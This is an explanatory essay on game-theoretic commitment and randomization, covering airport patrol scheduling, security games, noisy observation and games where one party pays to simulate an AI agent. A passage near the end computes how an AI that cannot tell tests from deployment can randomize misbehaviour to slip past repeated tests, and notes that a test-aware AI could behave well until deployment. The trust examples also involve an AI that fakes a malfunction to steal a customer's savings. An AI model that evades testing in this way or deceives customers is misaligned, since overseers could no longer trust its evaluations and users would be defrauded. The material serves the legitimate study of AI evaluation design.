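Security agencies have used this theory to schedule patrols. Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*, an interview with the computer scientist Milind Tambe, describes the original problem. The police had too few officers to staff checkpoints on all six roads into the airport and too few dogs to cover all eight terminals. Since August 2007, a program called ARMOR, which Tambe helped develop, has randomly chosen the times and places of checkpoints and dog patrols.

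According to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, the police's earlier schedule had one checkpoint a day, which stayed in place all day and moved through the locations in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who recorded the sequence could tell where the next checkpoint would be.

ARMOR models the police as a leader and possible attackers as followers who watch the patrols before choosing a target. It allows for several types of attacker with different payoffs, computes the best mixed strategy for the police to commit to, and draws each patrol schedule from it. Patrols tend to visit a target more often when an attack on it would do more damage.

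As in Pick-a-Hand, uneven odds are safer when the possible losses differ. If an undetected attack would cause a loss of 3 at one terminal and 1 at another, a single dog should spend three-quarters of its time at the first. That halves the average loss, from 1.5 with an even split to 0.75. Similarly, in Taylor and colleagues' model of the airport, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule protected it better than six on a schedule that treated all terminals alike.

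That comparison assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts and that the payoffs supplied by security experts are right. The researchers tested some of these assumptions. When they quadrupled the loss from successful attacks, the best strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. They also had people play the attackers in a game about pirates guarding treasure. Some players saw the guards' probabilities, some had partial information about them, and some had none. ARMOR's strategy did better than uniform randomization in every condition.

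Evidence from the airport itself is thinner. In January 2009, seven checkpoint stops turned up firearms and led to five arrests. But the police had also received a larger budget and were running several checkpoints instead of one, and the researchers had no access to figures from before ARMOR. Police managers and a team of Israeli transport security experts praised the system. Taylor and colleagues, who included some of ARMOR's developers, acknowledged that they had no effective measure of deterrence, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the patrols.

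Television stations and newspapers covered ARMOR widely. The model already assumes that attackers know the probabilities, so this publicity shouldn't help them, and experts told the researchers that visibility helped deter attacks. A leaked copy of next week's schedule would help attackers, because it would reveal the draws themselves.

### An attacker who may not be watching

The police can't be sure that an attacker has studied their patrols. If the attacker hasn't, the patrols can't influence its choice, and the strategy that is best against an attacker who has studied them may no longer be the best one to use. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out when the defender can ignore this problem. In their model, each patrol covers a set of targets called a schedule, and the attacker picks one target. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

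"Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games" proves that if a patrol that can cover a set of targets may also cover any subset of them, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the game in which the attacker observes nothing. The defender can then use the same probabilities whether or not the attacker can observe them. Los Angeles airport meets this condition because each dog or checkpoint covers one place at a time.

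The proof starts from the fact that the defender's equilibrium strategies in these games are exactly those that make the attacker's best option as bad as possible. Suppose a defender committed to a strategy that left the attacker a better option than that. The defender could rearrange its patrols to protect all the attacker's favorite targets a little better, while keeping the other targets less attractive. The attacker would still choose among the same favorites, and the defender would do better whichever one was attacked, so the original commitment wasn't optimal.

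The condition fails for air marshals, who have to fly round trips. In an example by Korzhyk and colleagues, a marshal can take either of two trips, and the attacker is interested only in the two flights of the first. The table shows the payoffs for those flights, after subtracting 10 from all the defender's payoffs, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.

| | Defender, marshal aboard | Defender, no marshal | Attacker, marshal aboard | Attacker, no marshal |
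|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight | 0 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Return flight | −12 | −13 | 3 | 4 |

If the marshal takes this trip with probability c, the attacker expects 5 − 3c from the outbound flight and 4 − c from the return. These are equal at c = 1/2, so a defender whose probabilities are visible should send the marshal on this trip half the time. The attacker then targets the outbound flight, and the defender loses 0.5 on average.

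If the attacker can't see the probabilities, the defender has no reason to send the marshal on a trip that nobody will attack. It always sends the marshal on the first trip, the attacker expects this and targets the return flight, and the defender loses 12.

The optimal commitment can also differ from the equilibrium strategy if the attacker can hit several targets at once. In another of the paper's examples, the defender has one patrol, the attacker has two attacks, and one target is very sensitive, but a patrol hardly reduces the damage there. If the attacker can see the patrol probabilities, the defender should patrol the sensitive target two-thirds of the time to drive the attacks elsewhere, and it loses 5 on average. If the attacker can't see them, the only equilibrium leaves that target unguarded, and the defender loses 12.5. In computer experiments, Korzhyk and colleagues found that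 optimal commitments were almost always equilibrium strategies when the attacker had one target, even without the condition on schedules, but often weren't when it had several.

### Hidden sensors in a network

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to sensors that watch for intruders in a network. The defender chooses which links to monitor, within limits on cost, computing capacity and false alarms, and the attacker chooses routes to valuable targets. The paper compares an attacker who sees nothing, one who sees only the probability of each sensor arrangement, and one who sees the actual arrangement.

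In its smallest example, two targets each have their own route, and the defender has one perfect sensor. The defender gains 1 for each attack it detects and loses 1 for each one it misses, while the attacker gains 3 from an undetected attack and loses 1 from a detected one. If the attacker can see where the sensor is, it takes the other route and the defender loses 1. If the defender places the sensor by a fair coin toss, the attacker expects to gain 1 on each route, so it attacks both, and the defender breaks even by detecting one attack and missing the other.

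The defender also breaks even in equilibrium if the attacker sees nothing, so all of its gain here comes from hiding the draw. Lin and colleagues identify further conditions under which the defender does equally well whether the attacker knows the probabilities or knows nothing.

Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's calculation harder. If the attacker knows the actual arrangement, it can find the safest route with a standard shortest-path method. If it knows only the probabilities, finding its best response is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large network. The defender's own problem is NP-hard too. In the networks small enough to check, the payoff from the researchers' approximate method differed from the exact payoff by an average of 0.433%.

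### Can others check the probabilities?

A leader gains influence only if the follower knows its strategy. Security researchers usually assume that attackers learn the probabilities by watching, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*. But a supplier would have to observe nearly 400 deliveries to estimate an inspection rate of around 50% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and the estimate would be out of date if the agent changed its rate during that time. Conitzer also studies defenders who can show only part of what they do.

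Software can make the check much faster, because a supplier who can run copies of the agent could collect a thousand simulated decisions before its first delivery. Its estimate of how often the agent skips inspections would then typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. If the agent skips 45% of inspections instead of 50%, the estimate will almost never come out above 50%, and the agent still gets 3.45. But the supplier has to be sure that the copies match the agent that will handle the real delivery.

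Once the supplier knows the probabilities, it doesn't need to know what the agent wants. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a follower who knows the leader's probabilities can choose its best response without knowing the leader's payoffs, whereas in a simultaneous game it needs those payoffs to predict what the leader will do. This is useful for an AI agent, whose goals may be hard for outsiders to establish.

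### The temptation to ignore the draw

Suppose the supplier has shipped good products and the agent's random draw comes up "inspect". Inspecting would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and can't change what is already in the truck, so an agent that reconsiders at this point will skip it. The same is true at every delivery, so a supplier who foresees this will ship poor products, and the agent's payoff will fall back to 2.

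The problem is worse in the inspection game than in matching pennies, where the agent is indifferent between its two options. Here the agent strictly prefers to skip the inspection, so a language model that reconsiders the choice at each delivery would keep finding a good argument for doing so.

Promising restraint can be hard, as the case of the air marshals shows. In principle, the marshals could satisfy the condition on schedules by acting as ordinary passengers on some of their flights. But Korzhyk and colleagues note that the marshals would then have to stand by if one of those flights were hijacked, and attackers would have to believe that they would.

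The police at Los Angeles airport can change ARMOR's schedules. *Deployed ARMOR protection* (2008) describes a safeguard that alerts the program's users when their changes seem to make the patrols less random. Taylor and colleagues reported that the police hadn't modified the recommended schedules.

The developer of an AI agent can remove the decision from the agent's control, for example by having a separate program draw the result and order the inspection. If the program uses a verifiable random function, the supplier can check afterwards that it followed each draw.

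A contract can also bind a party to the result of its randomization. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) considers a seller who knows whether a product is defective and advises a customer whether to buy it. The seller publicly commits to a lottery over payment schemes, such as different refunds for a defective product. Before giving advice, the seller privately sees which scheme is drawn, while the customer knows only the odds. After the customer decides, someone verifies the product's condition and the draw, and the seller must pay what the drawn scheme requires.

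The lottery can also be easier to design than a fixed promise. When the customer has two options, finding the seller's best fixed promise is NP-hard, but Geffner gives a fast method for finding the best lottery. That lottery needs at most two schemes, which differ in what they promise for a single condition of the product.

### When observation is slightly noisy

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argued that even a slight error in observing the leader's choice destroys the advantage of moving first. Suppose the agent decides whether to inspect, and the supplier then gets a signal of that decision that is wrong 1% of the time. If the supplier is sure that the agent always inspects, it will treat a signal of no inspection as an error and ship good goods anyway. But then the agent can skip the inspection and still get good goods. The only equilibrium in pure strategies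 is therefore the original one, in which the agent skips the inspection, the supplier ships poor goods, and the agent gets 2.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. The inspection game has one too. If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the agent inspects with probability 1 − ε. The supplier ships good goods whenever the signal indicates an inspection. When it doesn't, the supplier ships good goods with probability

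(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

With 1% noise, the agent inspects 99% of the time and gets 2.99 on average, almost the full 3. With 10% noise, it gets 2.875. Because the agent occasionally skips an inspection, a signal that it has skipped one is as likely to be true as false, which keeps the supplier paying attention to the signal.

The game also has another mixed equilibrium near the bad outcome, so the agent can't be certain of reaching the better one. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation.

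Huck and Müller ran an experiment on the dispute with 120 economics students in Berlin. The students played five rounds of a game with the same structure, with a new partner each round. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose the action that benefits the leader only if the follower responds to it.

| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Third round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
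| 0 | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 14 |

With 10% noise, most leaders began as Bagwell's argument predicts, but many changed their minds with experience. With 1% noise, nearly all leaders ended up using their advantage. Huck and Müller suspected that players in the games without noise had grown bored by the later rounds.

Mixed equilibria often help in larger games too. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in almost all games with several leaders and followers, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) describes an exception, in which the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. In that case, no mixed equilibrium with noise comes close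 to the outcome with perfect observation.

A small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise can. A follower who is sure of the action won't pay to check it, so the leader can change it unnoticed. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, this eliminates the value of commitment in several standard models of competition between companies, though the value returns if the players are less than fully rational.

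In the inspection game, mixing again solves the problem. Suppose checking the agent's decision lowers the supplier's payoff by 0.01. In one equilibrium, the agent inspects 99% of the time, and the supplier checks half the time and otherwise ships high-quality goods without checking. The agent gets 3, as it would if checking were free.

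## What changes when others can pay to simulate the agent?

Running a copy of an AI agent costs money, at least for computing time and the wages of whoever studies the results. In 2023, Kovařík and colleagues worked out how this cost affects both sides. Their model, called a simulation game, is an ordinary two-player game in which one player, the simulator, can also pay a cost c to learn which action the other player will take and play a best response to it. The simulated player either doesn't know whether this has happened or can't react to it. This is pure-strategy simulation, because the simulator learns the outcome of any randomization.

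### A trust game

Their main example is Alice, the customer from the first section who fears that an AI assistant will steal her savings. She has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers to let its AI manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and Bobble keeps all $150,000. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

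| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble earns more by having it defect. She expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Now suppose Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox. After simulating, she trusts the AI if it is going to cooperate and otherwise walks out. If the AI defects with probability d, she expects

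trust blindly: 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d

simulate first: 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting it without simulating. If she always trusted it blindly, it would always defect. In equilibrium she does each some of the time, so both must give her the same expected payoff, which requires d = 0.07. Bobble must also be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating earns it 25 whether or not Alice simulates. If she simulates with probability s, defecting earns it 150(1 − s) on average, which equals 25 when s = 5/6.

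On average, Alice gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25. Both do better than they would without simulation, although the AI still steals Alice's savings in about one in 86 deals.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because the old equilibrium still exists. If the AI defects at least 72% of the time, simulating it would reveal cooperation too rarely to justify the price of 7, so Alice walks out without simulating.

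The example is a special case of a theorem about what Kovařík and colleagues call generalized trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to a single action. If simulation is cheap enough, the game gains an equilibrium that is better for both players than any it had before. The theorem assumes that whenever the simulator has several best responses to an action, the other player gets the same payoff from each of them.

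### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more simulation

The same calculation for other costs gives d = c/100 and an average gain for Alice of 25 − 1.25c.

| Cost of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| More than 20 | 20% or more | Never | 0 | 0 |

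Alice simulates just often enough to keep Bobble indifferent between stealing and not stealing. Bobble doesn't care what she pays the programmer, so a lower price doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She would simulate more often if theft became more tempting. If it earned Bobble 300 instead of 150, she would simulate eleven times in twelve.

The cost of a simulation affects how often the AI defects, because Alice is willing to pay for one only if she is uncertain enough about what the AI will do. When a simulation costs 7, she would get 25 × 0.93 = 23.25 on average, before paying for the simulation, if she always knew the AI's action. She gets 16.25 by trusting it blindly. The difference is 7, so the information is worth exactly what it costs.

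Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally. The range of possible costs divides into a finite number of intervals. Within each interval, the simulator can keep the same strategy as the cost changes, while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the cost. So the simulated player's payoff is constant there. Bobble needs the cost to be below 20, but it gains nothing if simulation gets even cheaper, because all the savings go to Alice.

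If someone paid Alice to simulate the AI, she would do so every time. The AI's action would then be a visible commitment, and Bobble would make the AI cooperate.

### Games in which simulation hurts someone

Suppose an AI agent plays matching pennies for a stake of 1 against a predictor that can pay c to simulate it and learn which side it is about to play. If the agent mixes evenly, the predictor earns an average of 0 per round by guessing and 1 − c by simulating. It therefore simulates every round if c is below 1, and the agent loses 1 each time. At c = 0.9, the predictor gains only 0.1 per round, but the agent still loses 1.

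In Pick-a-Hand, where the agent hides one coin in its left hand or two in its right, the agent can make simulation less attractive by becoming more predictable. If simulating costs 0.2 coins, the agent uses its left hand 90% of the time in equilibrium. The predictor simulates half the time and otherwise picks the left hand. On average, the predictor earns 0.9 coins after costs and the agent loses one coin, compared with 2/3 of a coin without simulation.

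In a zero-sum game, pure-strategy simulation can never help the simulated agent. Let V be the average amount that the simulator can secure in the original game. When the simulator doesn't simulate, it plays a best response to the agent's overall probabilities, so the agent loses at least V on average. When it does simulate, it can respond to the agent's exact action, so the agent loses at least as much on average. The fee lowers the simulator's profit, but none of it goes to the agent.

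Simulation can also help the agent at the simulator's expense. In this example from Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator's payoff comes first.

| | Agent plays left | Agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the agent whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down and gets 2, while the agent gets 1. But an agent that expects to be simulated will choose right, because the simulator's best response is then up, which gives the agent 2 and the simulator only 1. Simulation can leave the simulator worse off in this way even if it is free and voluntary, because once the agent has settled on right, the simulator can't gain by choosing not to simulate.

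### When the draw stays hidden

An agent may have a source of randomness that the simulator can't predict. In 2024, Kovařík and colleagues studied what happens when the simulator can pay to learn the agent's probabilities but not which action it will randomly pick. They changed the numbers in the trust game slightly. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which his robot would use to make a $40,000 profit. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 to Bob. Simulating the robot costs $2,000.

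With pure-strategy simulation, this works much like the deal with Bobble. The robot defects 2% of the time, Alice simulates 80% of the time, and they gain 17.6 and 20.

With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only the probability q that the robot will cooperate. She should then trust it if

20q − 100(1 − q) ≥ 0,

which means q must be at least 100/120, or about 83.3%. If she does trust it, Bob expects

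20q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 80q.

Bob gets 20 from a robot that always cooperates and 20.8 from one that cooperates 99% of the time. He prefers the second because Alice won't walk out over a 1% risk. For the same reason, he can keep lowering q, the probability that the robot cooperates. At 85%, Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is 2, which just covers the cost of simulating it. But she has already spent that money by the time she sees the result, so she would trust an 84% robot too. Bob therefore lowers q all the way to 83.3%, which gives him 33.3.

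At that point, Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. She gains nothing from a worse robot either, since she walks out. Paying 2 to simulate the robot therefore always leaves her worse off, so she doesn't do it. But if she never simulates, Bob does best by sending a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out.

Both would have gained from a robot that cooperates 95% of the time, Alice by 12 after paying for the simulation and Bob by 24. But Bob has an incentive to lower the probability a little further, and Alice knows this. With pure-strategy simulation, he couldn't do this safely, because Alice would see from the simulation whenever the robot was about to defect.

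The inspecting agent in the previous section also lowered its probability of inspecting until the supplier was indifferent. That worked because the supplier could see the probability for free. Alice has to pay to simulate Bob, and he leaves her no gain to cover that cost.

### Partial trust

Mixed-strategy simulation can help if Alice has a safer way to do business. Suppose she can register the business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks, without the robot knowing. This halves both sides' profits but makes it harder for the robot to steal from her.

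| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts it partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice now chooses full trust over partial trust only if

20q − 100(1 − q) ≥ 10q − 25(1 − q).

This simplifies to 10q ≥ 75(1 − q), so q must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. The next table shows what happens after she simulates different robots, before subtracting her cost of 2.

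| Robot cooperates | Alice's choice | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full trust | 20 | 20 |
| 88.2% | Full trust | 5.9 | 29.4 |
| 88% | Partial trust | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| 71.4% | Partial trust | 0 | 14.3 |
| 0% | Walk out | 0 | 0 |

Bob now has a reason to stop at 88.2%, because below that his gain drops from 29.4 to 11.8. Stopping there leaves Alice with enough to pay for a simulation.

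Alice will pay to simulate only if she might learn something, so in equilibrium Bob occasionally sends a robot that always defects. If Alice would otherwise choose partial trust, simulating saves her 25 when she meets this robot. She gains nothing by simulating the 88.2% robot, because full and partial trust are then worth the same to her. For the expected saving to equal the cost of simulating, the chance of meeting the defector must be 2/25, or 8%.

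Alice's probabilities must make Bob indifferent between the two robots. If she simulates with probability s, the defector earns him 25(1 − s), and the other robot earns him 29.4s + 11.8(1 − s). These are equal at s = 9/29, or about 31%. The rest of the time, she chooses partial trust without simulating. On average, she gains 3.41 and Bob gains 17.24. With these payoffs, the arrangement works as long as simulating costs less than about 4.8.

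The safer option has to offer Alice more profit for each dollar at risk than full trust does. Under partial trust, she can gain 10 for every 25 she might lose, compared with 20 for every 100 under full trust. Lending half as much money wouldn't have the same effect, because it would halve both the profit and the possible loss, giving her 10 or −50, and her threshold for full trust would still be 83.3%. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in games with this kind of graded trust, mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player gains enough from cooperating under full trust.

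### If the robot sees Alice's move first

If the robot can see whether Alice has chosen full or partial trust before it acts, Bob can set a separate probability of cooperating for each. The robot could always defect under partial trust and cooperate 83.3% of the time under full trust. Alice would gain nothing on average from full trust and lose money from partial trust, so she again has no reason to pay for a simulation.

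Kovařík and colleagues proved that mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the simulated player sees the simulator's action before choosing its own. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never picks a response if another would be better for both. The result matters for AI agents because many act only after receiving a request or a payment, which may reveal how far the other side trusts them.

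### Trust and coordination

Simulation can also help players coordinate. In the data format game, two agents want to choose the same format, and both prefer A. If one of them can give up 0.1 of its payoff to simulate the other, the game has an equilibrium in which they get 0.95 and 1. That is better than the 2/3 each gets in the mixed equilibrium, but worse than the 2 each would get if they agreed on A.

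The benefit can be larger when trust is also a problem. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob choose between two projects at the same time and get nothing if they pick different ones. Either player can instead stay out and get 1. If they join the same project, Alice can trust Bob's robot or walk out. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, each player gets 20. If it defects, she loses 99 and Bob gains 40. If she walks out, Bob loses 99, and she gets 10 from the first project or 9 from the second.

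Without simulation, both stay out. Alice wouldn't trust a robot that was going to defect, and Bob would lose too much if she walked out. If she can learn the robot's probabilities for 0.9, Bob can send a robot to the first project 90% of the time and to the second 10% of the time, with the robot cooperating just often enough for Alice to trust it. She mixes between simulating and going straight to the first project. Simulating gets her 9 instead of nothing the 10% of the time that the robot is at the second project, an average gain of 0.9, which exactly equals the cost of simulating. She averages 9, and Bob gets about 21.7.

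This equilibrium is fragile. If Bob sent robots to the second project too often, Alice would start to simulate every time. Bob would then always choose the second project, which he slightly prefers. Alice would have nothing left to learn and would stop simulating, and both would end up staying out.

There is no quick general test for whether simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, for either one of them, or for their combined payoff. The proof joins two games. In the first, simulation always makes a good outcome possible. The second has an equally good outcome without simulation if and only if a given network contains a certain pattern of links. Determining whether simulation adds anything therefore requires determining whether the network contains that pattern, which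 was already known to be NP-hard.

Their 2023 paper has a similar result for pure-strategy simulation. It also has a more hopeful result for games whose payoffs have no special structure: if simulation is cheap enough, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

### Randomizing before or after deployment

In the first section, Alice beat Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot after simulating them, even though Bob had chosen among them at random. She gained nothing from mixed-strategy simulation of Uniform-bot, which makes its random choice only when it plays. The table shows what the predictor wins per round of matching pennies in these two cases and one in between, before subtracting the price of the simulation.

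| What the developer does | No simulation | Learns the probabilities | Learns the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys one agent that plays heads half the time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin to deploy an always-heads or an always-tails agent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin to deploy an agent that favors heads or one that favors tails, each 75% of the time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three methods produce heads half the time, so an outsider who sees only one action can't tell them apart. They differ in how much randomness remains when the predictor examines the agent. Shipping an agent with a random seed in its memory has the same weakness as the second method.

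If an agent needs to hide its action, its developer should therefore have the agent itself do all the randomizing, at the last moment. In Pick-a-Hand, a predictor who expects every copy of the agent to use the left hand two times in three learns nothing by paying to confirm it. More generally, with mixed-strategy simulation, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium at any positive cost, because the simulator already knows what to expect and would waste money by checking.

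But this can be a problem if an agent needs others to check it. In the partial trust game, Alice simulates only because Bob randomizes before deployment, by sending a defector 8% of the time. Suppose he replaced his two robots with a single one that cooperated just as often overall, about 81% of the time. Alice would learn nothing from simulating it, so she would choose partial trust without doing so. Bob would then do better by making the robot always defect.

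### A secret password

Some cooperation depends on keeping a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper, Alice invites Bob to join a startup that will earn each of them 100. Bob will keep his profit in an account with a four-letter password. If Alice guesses the password, she ends up with 200 and Bob with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which she values at −999.

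If p is her chance of guessing correctly, trying is worthwhile only if

200p − 999(1 − p) > 100,

so p must be above about 91.7%. There are 456,976 possible passwords. If Bob picks one at random, Alice won't try to guess it, and he can safely join.

With pure-strategy simulation, Alice can run a copy of Bob's decision process and see which password he will pick. If this costs less than 100, she earns more by stealing his money than by leaving it alone. Bob expects this and refuses to join, so both miss out on the 100 they could have earned. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that every password is equally likely, so Bob's money is as safe as it would be without simulation.

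In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues added a password to the partial trust game. Alice needs to check the robot before she trusts it, but Bob needs to keep his password from her. Mixed-strategy simulation shows her how often the robot will cooperate without revealing the password, so Alice and Bob can both gain. Pure-strategy simulation shows her whether the robot will cooperate but also reveals the password, and if it is cheap, Bob almost always stays out. Hidden randomness can therefore make cooperation possible for an AI agent that holds passwords or cryptographic keys.

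The price of simulation can serve a similar purpose. In one of the 2023 examples, Bob can choose between an honest project and a guessing game that is heavily rigged in his favor. Simulating Bob would let Alice win the guessing game, turning a loss of 150 into a gain of 150, but it would also let her steal an extra 100 from the honest project. If simulation is free, Bob expects her to steal from him and won't take part. If it is too expensive, he picks the rigged game, so Alice won't take part. At a price of 101, simulation is worth paying for to beat the rigged game but not to steal 100. Bob then nearly always picks the honest project and Alice simulates a quarter of the time. Alice gains about 100 and Bob about 75.

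### Weaker kinds of prediction

Other models fall between knowing the probabilities and knowing the draw. They differ in what the predictor learns and how much it pays.

| Model | What the predictor learns | Cost to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-strategy simulation | The exact action | Fixed |
| Mixed-strategy simulation | The exact probabilities | Fixed |
| Espionage game | A signal of the action, which may be wrong | Higher for a more reliable signal |
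| Oracle game | The exact action or nothing | Higher for a better chance of an answer |
| Translucent players | Sometimes, that the other player has changed its plan | None |

Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv introduced games with espionage in 2004. The literature review in *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) distinguishes two effects of spying in such games. The spy gains directly from the information, and the target may change its behavior because it knows about the spying, which can leave the target better off. The review describes a 2014 model by Barrachina and colleagues in which a monopolist can try to keep a rival out of the market by expanding its capacity. The rival has a spying system that imperfectly detects whether the monopolist has expanded. If both firms know how accurate the system is, the monopolist benefits from the spying, and it benefits more as the accuracy improves.

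*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) replaces the unreliable spy with an oracle that is never wrong but may not answer. A player pays the oracle an amount x and learns the other player's action with probability I(x). The paper's first example has the same payoffs as Pick-a-Hand, so it shows how our coin-hiding agent should respond to a predictor that can buy information.

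| Chance of an answer for a payment of x | Predictor pays | Chance it buys | Agent uses left hand | Agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(x + 1) − 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| √x | 1/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 2√x | 1/16 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |

In the first row, information is too expensive, so nothing changes. In the second, the predictor buys a one-in-three chance of an answer. When it gets no answer, it picks the left hand more often. This discourages the agent from switching to the safer left hand, so the agent keeps its usual odds.

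In the third row, the predictor buys only a one-in-two chance of foreseeing the agent's draw, although more would be cheap. As we saw earlier, an agent that expects the predictor to foresee more than half its draws should always hide a single coin on the left, and the predictor would then have no reason to buy information. As information gets cheaper, the predictor keeps buying a one-in-two chance, and the agent uses its right hand less often. Young and Belmonte found that these two responses alternate in larger games. As the price falls, the predictor buys more information for a while, and then the other player shifts towards safer actions.

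*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) leaves out the cost of simulation. In ordinary game theory, a player who considers changing its strategy assumes that the others won't react to the change. A translucent player thinks the others might notice and change their strategies. In *Translucent Players* (2016), the player assigns a probability α to this.

Suppose Alice plans to trust the AI and Bobble plans to make it cooperate. If Bobble switches to defection, it expects Alice to notice with probability α and walk out. Defecting is then worth 150(1 − α) to Bobble, so it should cooperate if α is at least 5/6, which is also how often Alice had to simulate in the first example. But Alice now gets the full 25, more than in that example, because she doesn't have to pay to find out what the AI will do and the AI never needs to defect to give her a reason to check.

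Halpern and Pass also asked which strategies remain possible if everyone is rational and each player believes the others would stay rational even if that player changed strategy. These are the strategies left after repeatedly removing any whose best possible payoff is lower than another's worst possible payoff. Cooperation remains possible for Bobble because it can earn 25, while defection can earn as little as 0.

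### Where the models may fail

The simulation games assume that the simulator always plays a best response to what it learns. This is why Bob could lower his robot's cooperation to 83.3%. If Alice could commit to rejecting any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time, Bob would have to meet that standard whenever she checked. But to carry out this threat, she would have to reject even a robot that cooperates 94% of the time, which would earn her 12.8 on average.

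Kovařík and colleagues also assume that simulation is perfectly accurate. In practice, Alice might run the robot a hundred times and count how often it cooperates. If the robot cooperates 88% of the time, her estimate would typically be off by about three percentage points, so she could easily mistake it for one that cooperates 85% of the time. They leave this kind of sampling to future work, along with games that have several stages or hidden information about the payoffs. They also let only one side simulate the other, whereas two AI agents might each be able to run a copy of the other.

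The agent Alice tests may also not be the one she later deals with. Bob could give her fake code or change the real code afterwards. He may also have honest reasons not to share the code, such as protecting trade secrets. The developer usually has some control over the cost of simulation too. In a zero-sum game, Bob would want to make his robot as hard to analyse as possible. If he needed Alice's trust, he might make it easy to understand or offer to pay for the simulation, though she would then be tempted to keep some of the money and test the robot less thoroughly.

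Most importantly, the agent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real thing. Even an agent that can't tell them apart has a small chance of evading tests if it randomizes. The repeated tests in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, which an agent fails if it misbehaves even once, can cover several scenarios. For example, an autonomous vehicle might face tests in the city, on the highway and in bad weather. Suppose an agent faces n tests and then one real task, and misbehaves each time with probability ε. The chance that it passes every test and then misbehaves in the real task is

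(1 − ε)^n × ε,

which is highest when ε = 1/(n + 1). With nine tests, the agent does best to misbehave 10% of the time, and it succeeds in about 3.9% of cases. Without randomness, an agent that can't tell the ten occasions apart would never succeed, because it would either fail the first test or behave well throughout.

An agent that recognizes the tests could succeed every time by behaving well until they ended. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers must allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Otherwise, the results may not show how a system will behave after deployment. The paper recommends using game theory to design tests and to check arguments that a system is safe because it passed them.

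## How do agents that simulate each other use randomness?

In the deals so far, only Alice could simulate. Suppose she now sends a robot too, and each robot can run a copy of the other. Alice's robot runs Bob's to see what it will do, but Bob's robot starts by running Alice's, which starts by running Bob's, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision. Randomizing can stop this chain, even in games where the agents have nothing to hide from each other.

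### Programs that read each other

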